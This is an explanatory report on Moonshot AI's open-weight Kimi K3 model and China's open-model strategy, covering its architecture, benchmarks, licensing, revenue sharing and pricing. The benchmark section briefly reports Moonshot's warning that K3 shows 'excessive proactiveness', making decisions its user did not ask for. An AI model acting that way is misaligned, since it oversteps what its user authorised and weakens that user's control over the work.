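# Kimi K3 and China's open-weight strategy in the US–China AI rivalry

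## Open-weight models and the events of July 2026

Kimi K3 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched it in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest model that anyone could download. The big American developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Moonshot also sells access, but it put K3 itself on the internet for others to copy, run and alter. Most leading Chinese developers do the same with at least some of their models, and the Chinese government praises the practice. But by the end of the month, American officials were talking about sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Chinese officials had been discussing whether to keep the country's best models within China.

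### What weights are

A language model processes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. To produce an answer, software turns the question's tokens into numbers and combines them, through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a huge set of fixed numbers called the model's weights. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing as "weights", and developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters.

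Training sets a model's weights, which start out roughly random. The model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights store much of what the model has learned, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Running the trained model to get answers is a separate process called inference, which uses computing power for every query.

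K3's weights are numbers stored in a file of 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The file would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model is much harder. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Few organizations can therefore run K3 on their own premises, although anyone can download it.

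### What a downloaded model allows

Most businesses that build on AI use an application programming interface (API) rather than handling a model's weights themselves. Their software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, and they pay by the token. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, with a discount to $0.30 per million for input that repeats an earlier request. Sending in a 100,000-token document and getting back a 5,000-token summary costs about 38 cents. A second answer of the same length about the same document costs about 11 cents.

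This is convenient and probably the right choice for most users. But an API customer depends on the developer, whose machines process the customer's data and who can change the model, raise the price or end the service. In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, switched off its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, for all users worldwide. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from them, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as Reuters recounted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Washington had lifted the controls on Fable by early July, but by then a business in Jakarta or Munich that had built a product on it had seen that a US company or the US government could cut off its access.

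No one can switch off a downloaded model in this way, and the copy still works if the original developer goes bankrupt or falls under an export ban. A hospital or ministry with the weights on its own machines can keep its records in the building. It can also change the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. Engineers call the result a derivative model. Cursor, an American company that makes tools for programmers, built its Composer 2 this way from an earlier Kimi model.

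A downloaded model stays as it was on the day of release, and its owner has no claim on the next version. Users without their own cluster still have to rent access, but they can choose among hosts and switch between them while keeping the same model. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to competing hosts. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot.

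### Open weight and open source

Politicians and journalists often call such models "open source". James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objects in Krywko's article: "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" An open-weight model comes with its weights, while an open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much is enough. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, distinguish the two by whether the code and training data are released.

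Open weights resemble a finished program more than its source code. A user can run and even alter them, but however the model is set up, no one can tell from its 2.8 trillion numbers which texts went into the training or what the developer left out. Landay thinks organizations should be careful for this reason, and worries that such models might "phone home in some ways with our data". A file of weights cannot open a network connection, but the software around it can, and so can a model that has permission to use tools on the internet. The danger of data being sent out therefore depends a good deal on the user's setup.

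K3 is an open-weight model rather than an open-source one. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of the software it uses for training. Lv does not list the training data among the published materials. Under the licence, large companies that sell access to models must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which traditional open-source licences do not require. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

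Officials have used the term "open source" more loosely. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applies it to an open-weight model in its title, and Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged the world to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Taken literally, "open source" would require more than Chinese companies generally release. Below, "open model" means an open-weight model.

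### From Llama to Kimi

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, helped to popularise open weights for large language models with Llama in 2023. Chinese developers by then had restricted access to advanced AI chips because of export controls that the United States introduced in 2022. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Krywko that Chinese laboratories "talk about it all the time". Chan connects the restrictions to open weights because a company that is short of chips can let other companies run its model on theirs. This can only be part of the explanation, as Krywko's article also allows, because Meta opened Llama without such a shortage.

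DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, drew worldwide attention to the approach in January 2025 with its R1 model. "DeepSeek moment" has since become the stock phrase for a Chinese newcomer challenging the best American systems with far less money and restricted access to chips. Moonshot followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters and a permissive licence under which only very large commercial products had to display the model's name. The models then grew quickly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, had both reached 1.6 trillion parameters before K3 appeared, according to the Reuters report *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) in The Straits Times.

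By mid-2026 the leading American frontier models (the most capable at a given date) were mostly closed, meaning that users could reach them only through services the developer controlled, while comparable Chinese models were mostly open. But OpenAI and Google had released the weights of less capable models, though not of their best ones, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released an open model, Inkling, on July 15, a day before K3. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three of the main Chinese developers, each had closed models as well as open ones.

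The pattern does not show that Beijing planned it. Lim and Wen write that the split suits Xi's message "while not necessarily by geopolitical design". The history gives this view some support, since an American company made the practice popular and Chinese companies had their own commercial reasons to adopt it. The pattern also may not last. Landay expects that the next strong open models could come from the big established players instead of "Alibaba or the Kimi people".

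### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University. Yang had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, worked at Google and Meta, and co-written two well-known papers on language models. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite album, and Kimi is Yang's English nickname.

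Moonshot AI's first product was the chatbot Kimi, which came out in October 2023 and became known for handling very long documents. For a time it was among the most popular chatbots in China, but by June 2025 it had fallen from third place to seventh in one ranking by monthly users. Moonshot released its K2 model the following month.

Moonshot is a private company of about 300 people, small compared with its American rivals, but it has large investors. Alibaba led a billion-dollar funding round in February 2024, and Tencent invested later that year. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot through its own Qwen models. This backing does not make Moonshot an arm of the state. The company has to win customers and satisfy investors, so its reasons for publishing weights may differ from the government's reasons for welcoming their release.

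### July 2026

K3 arrived in a crowded month:

- July 7: Reuters reports that Chinese officials have met leading technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.
- July 16: Twenty-nine countries sign an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).
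- July 16: Moonshot launches K3 on its apps and API and promises the weights by July 27.
- July 17: Xi opens the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a speech in favour of open AI.
- July 19: Moonshot stops taking new consumer subscriptions because demand has almost used up its computing capacity, as Liu and Zhang reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (2026).
- July 22: Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accuses Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.
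- July 23: British and American government bodies that test AI models issue an assessment of K3's cyber capabilities.
- July 27: Moonshot publishes the weights.
- July 27: China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American accusations and threatens countermeasures, in China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026).

Sources disagree about the launch date. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Thursday, July 16, while Reuters and Lim and Wen give July 17. Beijing Municipal Government, which is in the same time zone as Moonshot, also gives July 16, so time zones probably don't explain the difference. On either date, K3 appeared as WAIC opened, with foreign delegates and reporters present. Xi was attending the conference for the first time since it began in 2018. The launch contributed to a sharp fall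 in American and South Korean chip shares.

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after launching the model. Until then the open release was only planned, and customers had to go through Moonshot, as they would with a closed model. When Moonshot ran short of chips, no other company could serve the excess demand. The White House made its accusation five days before outside developers could download the model and examine it.

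Xi's call for the world to share AI fits awkwardly with China's own talks about restricting access to its models. Ten days before he made it, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led a month of meetings on possible limits. Two of its sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials had not settled anything, and any limits might apply only to future models. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that such limits could weaken Beijing's case to lower-income countries that China offers them cheap and open AI, while the United States offers more expensive and restricted AI.

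Strong models are expensive to make, and companies usually charge for every use of an expensive product. What does China gain by giving its models away, and what could make it stop? The Chinese government wants influence abroad and Chinese companies want customers, and for the moment open weights seem to serve both.

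## Kimi K3: what was released and how close it came to American models

In July 2026, K3 was close behind the best American models that the public could use and well ahead of every other open model. Moonshot reached that level with a very large model that uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. This design greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model, but not the memory.

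### A mixture of experts

K3 processes each token in 93 successive stages, called layers. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms the result with a large block of weights. In a conventional model, every token passes through the whole block. K3 is a "mixture of experts". In all but one of its layers, the block consists of 896 smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the 16 it scores highest. Two more experts process every token. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training and need not match subjects a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry.

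K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. That is 3.7% of the total, about twice the share of experts selected for each token (16 of 896), because every token also uses the attention weights and the two shared experts. The model does roughly 27 times less arithmetic per token than it would if it used every parameter.

A router can also send too many tokens to a few popular experts. Because operators spread the experts over many chips, some chips then fall behind while others stand idle. Moonshot AI's technical report describes a correction called Quantile Balancing, which adjusts the router's scores during training so that each expert gets close to an equal share, or one token in 56.

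Even so, K3 needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, K2, which used 32 billion parameters per token (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025).

### Long inputs and deep stacks

K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 pages, up from 128,000 tokens for K2. Long inputs take a lot of computing power because ordinary attention compares each new token with every token before it. For a million tokens, that is about half a trillion comparisons in each layer. The software must also keep data about every earlier token in memory while it produces the answer.

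Moonshot's remedy is Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size table of numbers instead of a growing record. For every token, the layer multiplies parts of the table by factors between 0 and 1 to fade old information, then adds the new information. Processing the millionth token in these layers therefore takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But a fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long document, so the other 24 layers keep full attention and compress their records. They can still retrieve an exact figure from page 3 to answer a question on page 1,500.

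Only 24 of the 93 layers keep a growing record, so that record takes up about a quarter of the space it would if every layer kept one. This is consistent with Moonshot's 2025 results for Kimi Linear, a much smaller experimental model. The technique cut that model's memory use by up to 75% and produced output up to six times as fast at a million tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Savings this large apply only to very long text, and someone asking a two-line question would notice little difference.

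The other new component, Attention Residuals, changes how information passes from layer to layer. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total in which every layer counts equally, so each layer's contribution is diluted as more layers are added. With Attention Residuals, a layer can give more weight to the earlier outputs that help it most. K3 does this with groups of 12 layers because keeping all 93 outputs separate would take too much memory and communication between chips.

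In an earlier Moonshot experiment, a model with this change matched an ordinary one with 20% less training computation. Moonshot AI advertises the same result as "~25% higher training efficiency". Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, citing the technical report, puts the added overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in inference, which still leaves a clear gain.

Moonshot says its combined changes, including sparser use of experts and better training data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. K3's recipe should therefore reach a given quality with about 40% of the computation that K2's recipe would need. K3 was not necessarily cheaper to train, though, because it is far larger. Outsiders can inspect the finished weights, but to test the efficiency claim they would have to train models with both recipes. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, from 48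 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, which at least makes a steady engineering gain plausible.

### What it takes to run K3

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits each, or half a byte. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes because the attention weights and a few other parts are stored at higher precision, and every group of 32 compressed weights also needs a scaling factor. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Moonshot used rounded weights in the later stages of training to adapt the model to the lost precision.

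Although each token uses few experts, the next token may need different ones, so all the experts have to be in fast memory. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard chip for this work, has 80, and K3's weights alone would fill twenty of them, with no room left for users' conversations. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can hold the weights, and a version of the model card for Dell customers lists a server with B300s as compatible. Eight B300s are probably near the minimum for running K3 at a useful speed. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators because inference becomes more efficient when many chips with fast connections share the work.

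A national laboratory or a cloud company can manage this. A hospital or a small ministry would more likely rent K3 from a host, which means sending its data to someone else's computers. An organization that needs strict control over its data may be better off with a smaller, weaker open model.

### The launch results

Moonshot said in its launch post that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and those two models among the known limitations. Outside tests mostly supported that assessment, and the admission makes the company's other claims somewhat easier to believe.

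Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests of mostly practical work. The leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60 and 59. The next open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, and Moonshot's own K2.6 scored 44. K3 was therefore closer to the American leaders than to other open models.

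K3 did even better on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. It entered the ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in first place, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the general text ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Arena's votes record preferences, so an attractive page can win even if its code is hard to maintain.

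The table gives some of the July results. Higher is better throughout, but the scales differ from row to row.

| Test | What it covers | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who tested K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Nine tests combined | 57 | 60 | 59 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,743 | Artificial Analysis |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | Artificial Analysis |
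| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | Moonshot AI |
| FrontierSWE | Very difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | Moonshot AI |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long software tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Moonshot AI |

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, as chess does. On the usual Elo scale, the 92-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 means that a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

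K3 did best on long practical tasks, especially programming, and was weaker in science and expert knowledge. Of the nine coding tests on the model card, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, which is some reason to doubt the scores, but they hold up where a check exists. K3 scored 67.3 on the official DeepSWE leaderboard, which uses different software to connect the model to its tools, compared with the 67.5 Moonshot reported.

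A bigger problem is that safeguards sometimes interfered with the American models during testing. Fable 5 hands some sensitive requests to a weaker model. According to the model card, this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, the test where K3 had its largest coding lead over Fable 5. On Moonshot's own coding test, a guard against cyberattacks stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 80 tasks. The lower scores reflect what customers would get if their work set off the safeguards, but they are a poor guide to which company has the more capable model.

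Independent tests also found weaknesses that a single score does not show. When K3 did not know the answer to a factual question, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of saying it did not know, up from 39% for K2.6, although it also knew more answers. On a private test of long office projects, K3 came second only to Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis found that it took about two and a half times as long per task. Moonshot itself warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make decisions its user did not ask for. These weaknesses support Axios's caution on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model would do real work.

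### How to measure a gap in months

Politicians and journalists often measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. A widely used figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

To estimate a Chinese model's lag, CAISI tests many models and combines each one's results into a single capability score. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. CAISI plots the scores of the best public American models by release date and draws a trend line through them. The Chinese model's lag is the time since that line passed its score.

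The lag in months therefore depends on how fast American models are improving as well as on how good the Chinese model is. If a Chinese model is 200 points behind, the lag is eight months when the American trend line rises by 25 points a month, but four months when it rises by 50. The lag can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag more directly, by finding the older closed model that an open one most resembles. On its narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between two American models from August and November 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI used these matches to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI estimated a longer lag of eight months for one of the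 same models, but the two estimates could both be right, because AISI's covers only cyber skills and CAISI's covers several fields.

K3's own lag is less certain. CAISI placed it on the same kind of chart in July but called the comparison preliminary, and K3's cyber score there came from a single test with 41 tasks. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis ranking allow a rough estimate. K3 scored below Fable 5, which had come out in June, but above every older public model, so on those tests it was at least a month behind and probably well under six months. Axios wrote that American executives and officials had been taking comfort in estimates of six to twelve months.

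Axios's headline said that China had "erased" the American lead. This overstates K3's results, since even the evidence most favorable to K3 placed it behind two American models overall. All these comparisons also exclude models that developers have finished but not released. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Moonshot does, the gap between the laboratories is wider than the gap between their released models.

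### The market reaction

Chip shares fell in response to the launch, and ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) recalls investors' worry about the cost advantages of Chinese AI development. Investors had a similar fear after DeepSeek released R1. If Chinese companies can build nearly equal models with fewer chips, the world may need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

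K3 is weak evidence for that. It has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, it runs best on a large cluster, and Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within three days. All of this suggests more demand for chips.

K3 threatens companies that sell access to closed models, because a customer who can get nearly the same work from K3 has less reason to pay a premium for Fable 5. Other Chinese developers were close behind. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba presented an early version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights too.

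### Where K3 stands in December 2026

K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model. The company launched K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. The new model is K3 with much more of the training that comes after basic text prediction, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces what works. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, although Franzen (2026) gives three trillion in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot also changed the 24 full-attention layers so that each consults at most 2,048 selected earlier positions for each new token.

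At launch, K3.1 Pro appeared to be closer to the frontier than any earlier open model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5, on which Opus 5.5 still scored 58, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and K3.1 Pro fell to 46. The models were the same, but the new version used different questions, which widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12.

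One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Artificial Analysis had been adding private questions since September "to prevent gaming", and in version 5 tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis reported the widest gaps on two tests outside the private part. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research on a computer, while the best American models scored 68% and 63%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model and slightly better than Moonshot itself had reported. Version 5 gives more weight to science, where K3 was already weak in July, and that change probably matters at least as much as the private questions and answers.

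For the same reason, K3's 57 points from July are not comparable with a score from December. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* lists K3 at 44 points on version 4.3.2, with the same weights and maximum effort as before. The company now marks K3 as deprecated and recommends K3.1 Pro. K3 is far behind on the newer tests, scoring 27% on HLE-Diamond and 8% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

American companies have meanwhile released newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November 17, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on version 5 of the index, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59. K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best model, scored 46 three weeks earlier. The two sets of scores are roughly comparable, since Opus 5.5's score changed by only one point in between, so K3.1 Pro is about 16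 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and further behind Fable 5.2. The order at the top also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, which range from chip design to law, though they found it poor at software engineering.

Moonshot still leads among open models. Z.ai and DeepSeek gained ground on K3 after July, but GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 32 on version 5 in October, 14 points below K3.1 Pro. Both also scored below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model.

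## How Moonshot earns money from a model anyone can download

Moonshot earns money from K3 by selling subscriptions to its apps, charging for API use, and taking a share of what some other companies earn from hosting the model. The share is new, since for the year before K3 other companies could sell access to Moonshot's open models without paying it anything.

### The shortage of chips

Moonshot needs other companies to host K3 because it cannot serve all its customers itself. According to TMTPost's *Kimi 半年三次道歉*, demand nearly filled Moonshot's chips within 48 hours of the launch, so the company paused new subscriptions in July. New subscribers would have paid a fixed monthly fee while adding work to chips that were nearly full, which would have slowed the service for everyone else.

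The shortage began well before K3. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API ran short of capacity soon after the release of K2.5 in January, and that some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars for priority. Moonshot also gets a large part of its computing power from a competitor, Alibaba, through an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report that TMTPost cites.

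A developer of closed models that runs out of chips has to find more or turn customers away. With open weights, Moonshot can draw on chips that other companies have already paid for, an advantage that Kyle Chan of Brookings described to Krywko as "like an amplifying effect." Moonshot can reach far more users than its own chips could serve, while still selling its API and subscriptions alongside the other hosts.

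Chan said this before the weights came out, and expected large platforms such as Databricks, an American data company, to offer K3. Databricks now has terms of use for Kimi models on its platform. Microsoft's customers could use K3 through the hosting company Fireworks AI within three days of the release, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, Huawei announced that two of its AI computing systems could run the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hosts in China may therefore be able to serve K3.1 Pro without Nvidia chips.

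Outside hosts also reach customers Moonshot would struggle to win directly. Some companies will not send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers but might use a Chinese model on Amazon's servers or their own.

But the hosts did not solve the problem for Moonshot's own subscribers, whose requests still go to Moonshot. In late October, TMTPost found many paying users complaining of messages telling them to try again later or upgrade. Under the licences of Moonshot's earlier models, those models could also become popular on other companies' computers without earning Moonshot anything.

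### The Kimi K3 License

The licence that Moonshot AI published with K3 starts with a broad grant. Anyone may use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model free of charge, and may make derivative models from it. The grant covers the weights, the code that comes with them and the documentation. Five numbered clauses then set conditions:

1. Anyone who passes on K3, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the permission notice. Users must also obey the law.
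2. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates together have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.
3. A commercial product that uses K3 and has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K3" prominently on its interface.
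4. Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to internal use. They also do not apply to anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner".
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The second clause is the one that brings in money. Its threshold applies to all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it. A start-up that earns $5 million a year could still host K3 for free.

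Clause 2 depends on what counts as selling access, which the licence calls "Model as a Service" and defines as letting outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. An ordinary API fits this definition, but a programming tool that uses K3 only inside its own features does not, and neither does a service that only passes requests to someone else's servers. The maker of such a tool would not need a separate agreement with Moonshot, although a very successful product would have to show the Kimi name.

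For companies that sell model access, the clause covers more than hosting. Google, for example, sells access to its Gemini models and has far more than $20 million in revenue, so it would need an agreement before using K3 in any commercial product, even one that gave customers no direct access to the model.

The internal-use exemption does not cover use that makes K3's outputs available to third parties. A hospital that sends patients letters written by K3 would probably not be exempt. This makes no difference to the hospital, because it does not sell model access and has no product large enough for the branding rule. Losing the exemption could matter to a cloud company that used K3 to write reports for clients.

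K3's licence keeps much of the wording of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence, but as Willison points out, it no longer uses the name. Descriptions of it as "modified MIT" are therefore wrong. That term applies to K2's licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and which added only the branding rule to the MIT text.

### A share of the clouds' revenue

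The licence does not say what a large host must pay. In August, three people told Reuters that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds (*Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). The talks were at an early stage. One of the sources said the companies had yet to settle how to split the revenue, who could see which data, and how to audit the number of tokens sold. The audit matters because Moonshot cannot count the tokens K3 produces on other companies' machines.

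Some smaller cloud companies had already signed. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July without giving the rate.

Amazon was the first of the three American companies to follow. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that K3 became available on Amazon Bedrock, the company's platform for AI models, on September 21 under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model, but the report did not give the percentage. Alibaba's cloud had a similar arrangement, and Moonshot was still negotiating with other foreign clouds. The report did not mention a deal with Microsoft or Google.

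Amazon's case is a fairly clean test of what the new licence achieved. Bedrock had offered Kimi K2.5 since February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), under a licence that gave Moonshot no claim to a share of the revenue. Seven months later, Amazon agreed to share revenue on K3. Moonshot's weights had become valuable enough for Amazon to pay for them, even though it could technically download them for free.

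If a customer spends $4.50 on K3 through a host that pays Moonshot the full 30%, Moonshot receives $1.35 without using any of its own chips. That is extra income if Moonshot's chips are already fully used. If they are idle, though, the sale may have replaced a direct one that would have brought in the whole $4.50, minus running costs. The arrangement therefore suits a company that is short of chips. TMTPost compares it to selling wholesale to cloud providers instead of retail to millions of subscribers.

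The fee may also keep prices up. Hosts of a free model can undercut one another until they barely cover the cost of their chips, but a host that owes Moonshot 30% has less room to cut prices. Most of K3's first hosts on OpenRouter matched Moonshot's prices, which would fit this explanation.

The contracts, however, make Moonshot's American business easier for Washington to shut down. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who worked in the Biden administration, has argued that American courts might not let the government ban the use of weights that anyone can download, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot is much easier to ban. The government could put the company on a sanctions list or use a Commerce Department rule against risky technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries.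 American hosts would then have to drop K3 or break the law.

In *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online presented the talks as evidence of a rift between Washington's narrative and the market. Amazon's decision does suggest strong demand from American companies, but that demand does not protect their suppliers from sanctions.

### How cheap K3 is

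K3 only partly fits Chinese models' reputation for being very cheap. At its July prices, a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 tokens of output cost $3.00 for the input plus $1.50 for the output, or $4.50. The table gives the cost of the same job on other models, using the July list prices in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* and the October price of K3.1 Pro from Franzen. The last column gives the cost of a second job on the same input, with the discount for repeated input.

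| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | First job | Second job on the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 / $4 | $1.35 | $0.56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $4.50 | $1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 | $4.50 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $8.00 | $3.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $15.00 | $6.00 |

K3 cost less than a third as much as Fable 5, but more than three times as much as K2.6, Moonshot's previous model. It cost the same as Sonnet 5, a mid-range American model that performed less well.

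List prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was 44% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol in the example above but only about 10% cheaper per task, probably because it used at least 50% more tokens.

Other Chinese models were far cheaper than K3. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04, less than a twentieth of K3's cost. Both were weaker, but they may be good enough for a job like sorting a million customer emails. A business looking for the cheapest acceptable model in July had little reason to choose K3. K3 made more sense for work that would otherwise have gone to Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

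K3 produced 132 million output tokens on the index's nine tests, compared with 166 million for K2.6. But at list prices, K3's output cost about $1,980, roughly three times the $660 for K2.6. Even at the higher price, customers came faster than Moonshot could serve them.

Moonshot lowered its prices in October. K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than K3 and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so the example job costs $3 instead of the roughly $6 it would cost with Opus. A faster version costs twice as much and, according to Moonshot, runs two to three times as fast. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, are still cheaper.

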